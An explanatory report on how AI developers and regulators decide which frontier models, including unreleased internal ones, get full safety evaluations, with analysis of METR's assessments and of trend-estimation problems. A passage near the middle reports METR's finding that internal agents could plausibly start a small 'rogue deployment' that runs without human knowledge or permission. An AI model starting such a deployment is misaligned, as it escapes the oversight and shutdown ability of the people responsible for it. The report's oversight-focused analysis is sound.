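In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions two models, Model 1 and Model 2, that it has no plans to release publicly. Their abilities may be unremarkable. METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 appeared in the models' system cards, which Anthropic publishes when it releases a model, so a model that stays internal would need a different kind of report.

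METR's broader assessments of a company can cover internal models, but outsiders may not know which models they are reading about. In its November 5 assessment, METR called a snapshot of Mythos 5.2 "Model 3 Early". Readers learned its identity four days later, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

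## Developers' documents: which of their own models they test in full

Developers can test any of their own models, including those outsiders never see, but they don't test them all equally thoroughly. The largest companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they look for dangerous capabilities, what they will do if they find any, and when a model needs a full evaluation rather than a lighter check.

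### From fixed triggers to judgment

Early frameworks set numerical intervals for testing. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of further progress on a trained model. Anthropic also started with a three-month interval. According to its policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), it once finished a round of tests three days late because staff wanted more time for elicitation, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason before it answers, which can make a model look weaker than it is.

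Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required a comprehensive assessment only for a model notably more capable than the last one assessed, meaning a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements after training. Anthropic could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger ones.

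The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), drops the compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all public models, plus any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes internal models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research.

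If Anthropic releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than any it has analyzed before, it must analyze that model separately. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model meets this description. Anthropic may decide this well after employees start using the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model whose dangerous capabilities reach the High level. At the Critical level, it requires them during development too, even for a model OpenAI never plans to release, so OpenAI has to test some models long before launch to know whether they have reached that level. OpenAI starts with automated tests and adds slower, more expensive work, such as testing by outside experts, when the results call for it. According to *Updating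 our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group can request further evaluation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

| Framework | What calls for a full evaluation | What allows less |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months since the last report; a significantly more capable release; an internal model with significantly greater risks | Analyzing similar models together, with a justification |
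| OpenAI, April 2025 | A deployment, including a major internal agent, that could plausibly reach a danger threshold | An existing report that already addresses the risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The first outside release of a new frontier model; a later version with meaningful new capabilities | A later version without them |

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" let the developer decide whether a model needs the full set of tests. To decide, the developer has to run some lighter tests first, and if those miss a new ability, nobody runs the test that would have found it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself.

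Risk reports and their reviews can also lag behind model releases. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of July 15, and METR published its review of the report's automated research section on November 5, 16 weeks after that date. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

### When a stronger model's tests can cover a weaker one

A developer with ten models on sale can save a lot of work by testing the strongest one fully and arguing that the others must be safer. For one kind of harm, such as break-ins to computer networks, the argument can be written as

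expected harm = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model then succeeds.

A finding that a stronger model is safe enough should also apply to a weaker one if the weaker model is no better at any relevant task, has safeguards at least as good, and has no special training or tools that would invalidate the comparison. The weaker model would then be no more likely to succeed at those tasks, and misuse would be no more likely to get past its safeguards.

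The argument fails most easily because "weaker" usually refers to overall capability. A small model trained only on protein data can be useless at conversation and still design proteins better than any general assistant, and testing the assistant does not measure that ability. Large general models also vary by subject. Epoch AI found that Claude and Gemini models departed in different directions from the scores their overall capability predicted. A developer therefore needs at least a quick test of the weaker model in each area where it could do serious harm.

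Safeguards often differ between large and small models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, under a lower standard of protection than the larger Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had found in testing that Haiku posed only a limited risk of helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This is consistent with the "sufficiently far away" rule in force at the time. Anthropic couldn't have relied on Sonnet's results, which concerned a model with stronger protections, so it needed evidence about Haiku itself. The system card reports separate tests of Haiku.

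By contrast, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. In a hypothetical example, the model succeeds at 60% of harmful hacking tasks without safeguards, and Fable's filters stop 98% of attempts. Fable users would then succeed 1.2% of the time, and Mythos users, without those filters, 60% of the time. One capability test can measure the 60% rate for both products. The test of Fable's filters applies only to Fable, and using it for Mythos would underestimate the risk by a factor of 50. For Mythos, Anthropic has to check other protections, such as how carefully it vets the organizations it admits.

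A weaker model can overtake a stronger one with special training or tools. A developer might train a small model intensively on computer security, or give it a scaffold that the larger model lacked during testing. Opus 4.5's results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard rose sharply with a new scaffold. Customers can make such changes too if the developer lets them train the model further or download its weights. OpenAI's framework treats a major change in how people can use a model, such as the release of its weights, as a possible reason for a new evaluation.

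The number of attempts also matters, and comparisons of two models' scores leave it out. Suppose a strong model succeeds at a task 30% of the time and costs $10 an attempt, while a weak one succeeds 5% of the time and costs $1. For $10, someone can run the weak model ten times and get at least one success with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

if the attempts are independent. The weak model is then the more dangerous one per dollar, at least for tasks where the user can tell which attempt worked.

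The argument works only from stronger models to weaker ones, so it can't show that a new model more capable than any before it lacks an ability. It is also much less useful for behavior than for capability, because a weaker model isn't necessarily better behaved. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for seeming to accept past models' behavior as possible evidence that a new model is aligned (reliably does what its developers intend). An older model's good record doesn't show how its successor will behave once it can do things the older model couldn't.

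### How the EU Code treats similar models

The European Union included a version of this argument in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, but Meta refused. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires.

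The Code calls for a full risk assessment before a company puts a model on the European market, and lighter tests at points the company chooses throughout the model's life. Those points might depend on elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access. *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), a developer's framework hosted on METR's website, follows this pattern, with separate trigger points for "lighter-touch" and full evaluations.

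A company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has itself gone through the full process. The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for hacking and fail to qualify for biological weapons. For each risk, the company must show that:

- it doesn't foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
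- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light benchmark, within a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference in design, capabilities, behavior, tools or safeguards would increase the risk.

These conditions cover most of the weaknesses described above. Under them, Anthropic could argue that Fable 5.2 is at least as safe as Mythos 5.2, but not the reverse.

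The benchmark condition is hard to apply because scores are noisy. Suppose a model is truly 2 points worse than the reference on each of ten benchmarks, and the measured difference has a standard error of 2 points. The model will score lower on any one benchmark 84% of the time, but on all ten only 18% of the time if the errors are independent. A rule requiring lower scores on all ten would therefore usually reject a model that really is weaker. Allowing a margin of 2 points raises its chance of passing to 79%, but a model that is truly 1 point better than the reference on a dangerous task would then pass that benchmark 69% of the time. More repeats would help with both errors but use up some of the savings.

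The Code exempts a similarly safe model from independent outside evaluation for the risk in question. Its other exemption is for companies that search early and properly but can't find a qualified evaluator, and they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Outside evaluators will therefore tend to see models that developers regard as new or more dangerous. This is a sensible use of their time, but it means nobody outside the company checks whether a model deserved its exemption.

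### California and New York on internal use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on companies that develop such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also explain how they review those risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

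The public learns much less about internal models than about released ones. California requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The developer doesn't have to list its internal models or publish their scores, and a highly capable model trained with less computation could fall below the computation threshold for these rules.

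New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's SB 53 closely. Like SB 53, the amended act requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and report on it to the state. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

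OpenAI (2026) presents its governance framework as a response to both the California law and the European Code. However, outsiders trying to judge coverage mainly learn about a company's procedure from these rules. They don't get scores for each internal model.

### Four companies' internal models in early 2026

The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment ran from February 16 to March 16. METR's summary doesn't name the models.

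METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It combined its own tests of the internal models with tests of public models, information from the companies and an exercise in which a tester looked for weaknesses from inside Anthropic. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they didn't have the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

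METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But each could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out after seeing bad results. If one did, its results would be missing because they were bad, and the four that stayed would look more typical of the industry than they were.

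METR also let companies anonymize information, tried not to invite comparisons between them, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its conclusions. The report is therefore good evidence about the general state of internal AI in early 2026, but not about which company had the strongest model. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

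### What unreleased models add to a trend

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use for its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Brinsa adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models.

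METR's central finding of a roughly twofold speedup relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

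Commentators disagree about how much the internal models matter here. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be explained more simply, by one large jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the newer internal models rule out that explanation and raise the estimated speedup from about 1.7, the figure in a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to 1.9. In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist replies that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 is already visible in Epoch AI's public index.

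Both can be right, because public scores can show that Anthropic sped up and internal ones help show that the faster rate continued. Neither set of scores identifies the cause. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speedup in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of training, reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year later. METR thinks that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this judgment substantially uncertain and agrees that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as an explanation.

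Under its own rules, Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it sees or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and if automated research is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. In its example, progress that normally multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year would have to multiply it by 81. The comparison must also hold against the fastest extended period of progress without much help from AI, so a speedup measured from an unusually slow period isn't enough. Once a model crosses this threshold, a heavily redacted Risk Report about it must go to an outside reviewer.

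When a trend is based only on public models, the effect of leaving out unreleased ones depends on the delay between internal use and release. If the delay is constant, every point on the chart is late by the same amount, so the slope is correct but the chart understates how capable the company's models are today. For example, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 existed at least 47 days before release. METR's recent trend line rises 29 points a year, so 47 days of progress equals about 3.7 points.

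If the delay between internal use and release changes, the slope of the trend is wrong too. Suppose a company holds models back for four months at the start of a year but only one month at the end. Its releases over those 12 months reflect 15 months of internal progress, so the public trend looks 25% too fast. If the delay instead grows from one month to four, the releases reflect only nine months of progress, and the trend looks 25% too slow. METR avoided part of this problem by using the date when a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which also lets it date models that Anthropic never released. An analyst must use the same kind of date for every model, because mixing internal dates with release dates would distort the trend.

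Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that AI companies also run their models with vastly more computation than ordinary users can afford. If so, even a public model can do more inside the company than it does in public tests.

### Why developers keep results private

In its policy, Anthropic lists four main reasons for redacting a Risk Report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The commercial reason mattered most for METR's November assessment. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, defended the redactions on that ground but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. The commercial and safety reasons overlap, because faster progress by competitors could also be a safety problem.

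Anthropic attributed the large gains behind Mythos Preview to human research, and said that interviews with the people involved had confirmed this. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes its admission that the interviews were its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". To prove who made the advances, Anthropic would have had to describe them publicly.

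METR faced the same difficulty in November, and says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations anyway. Because readers can't see the data, they have to trust METR's judgment, which makes its independence more important. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.
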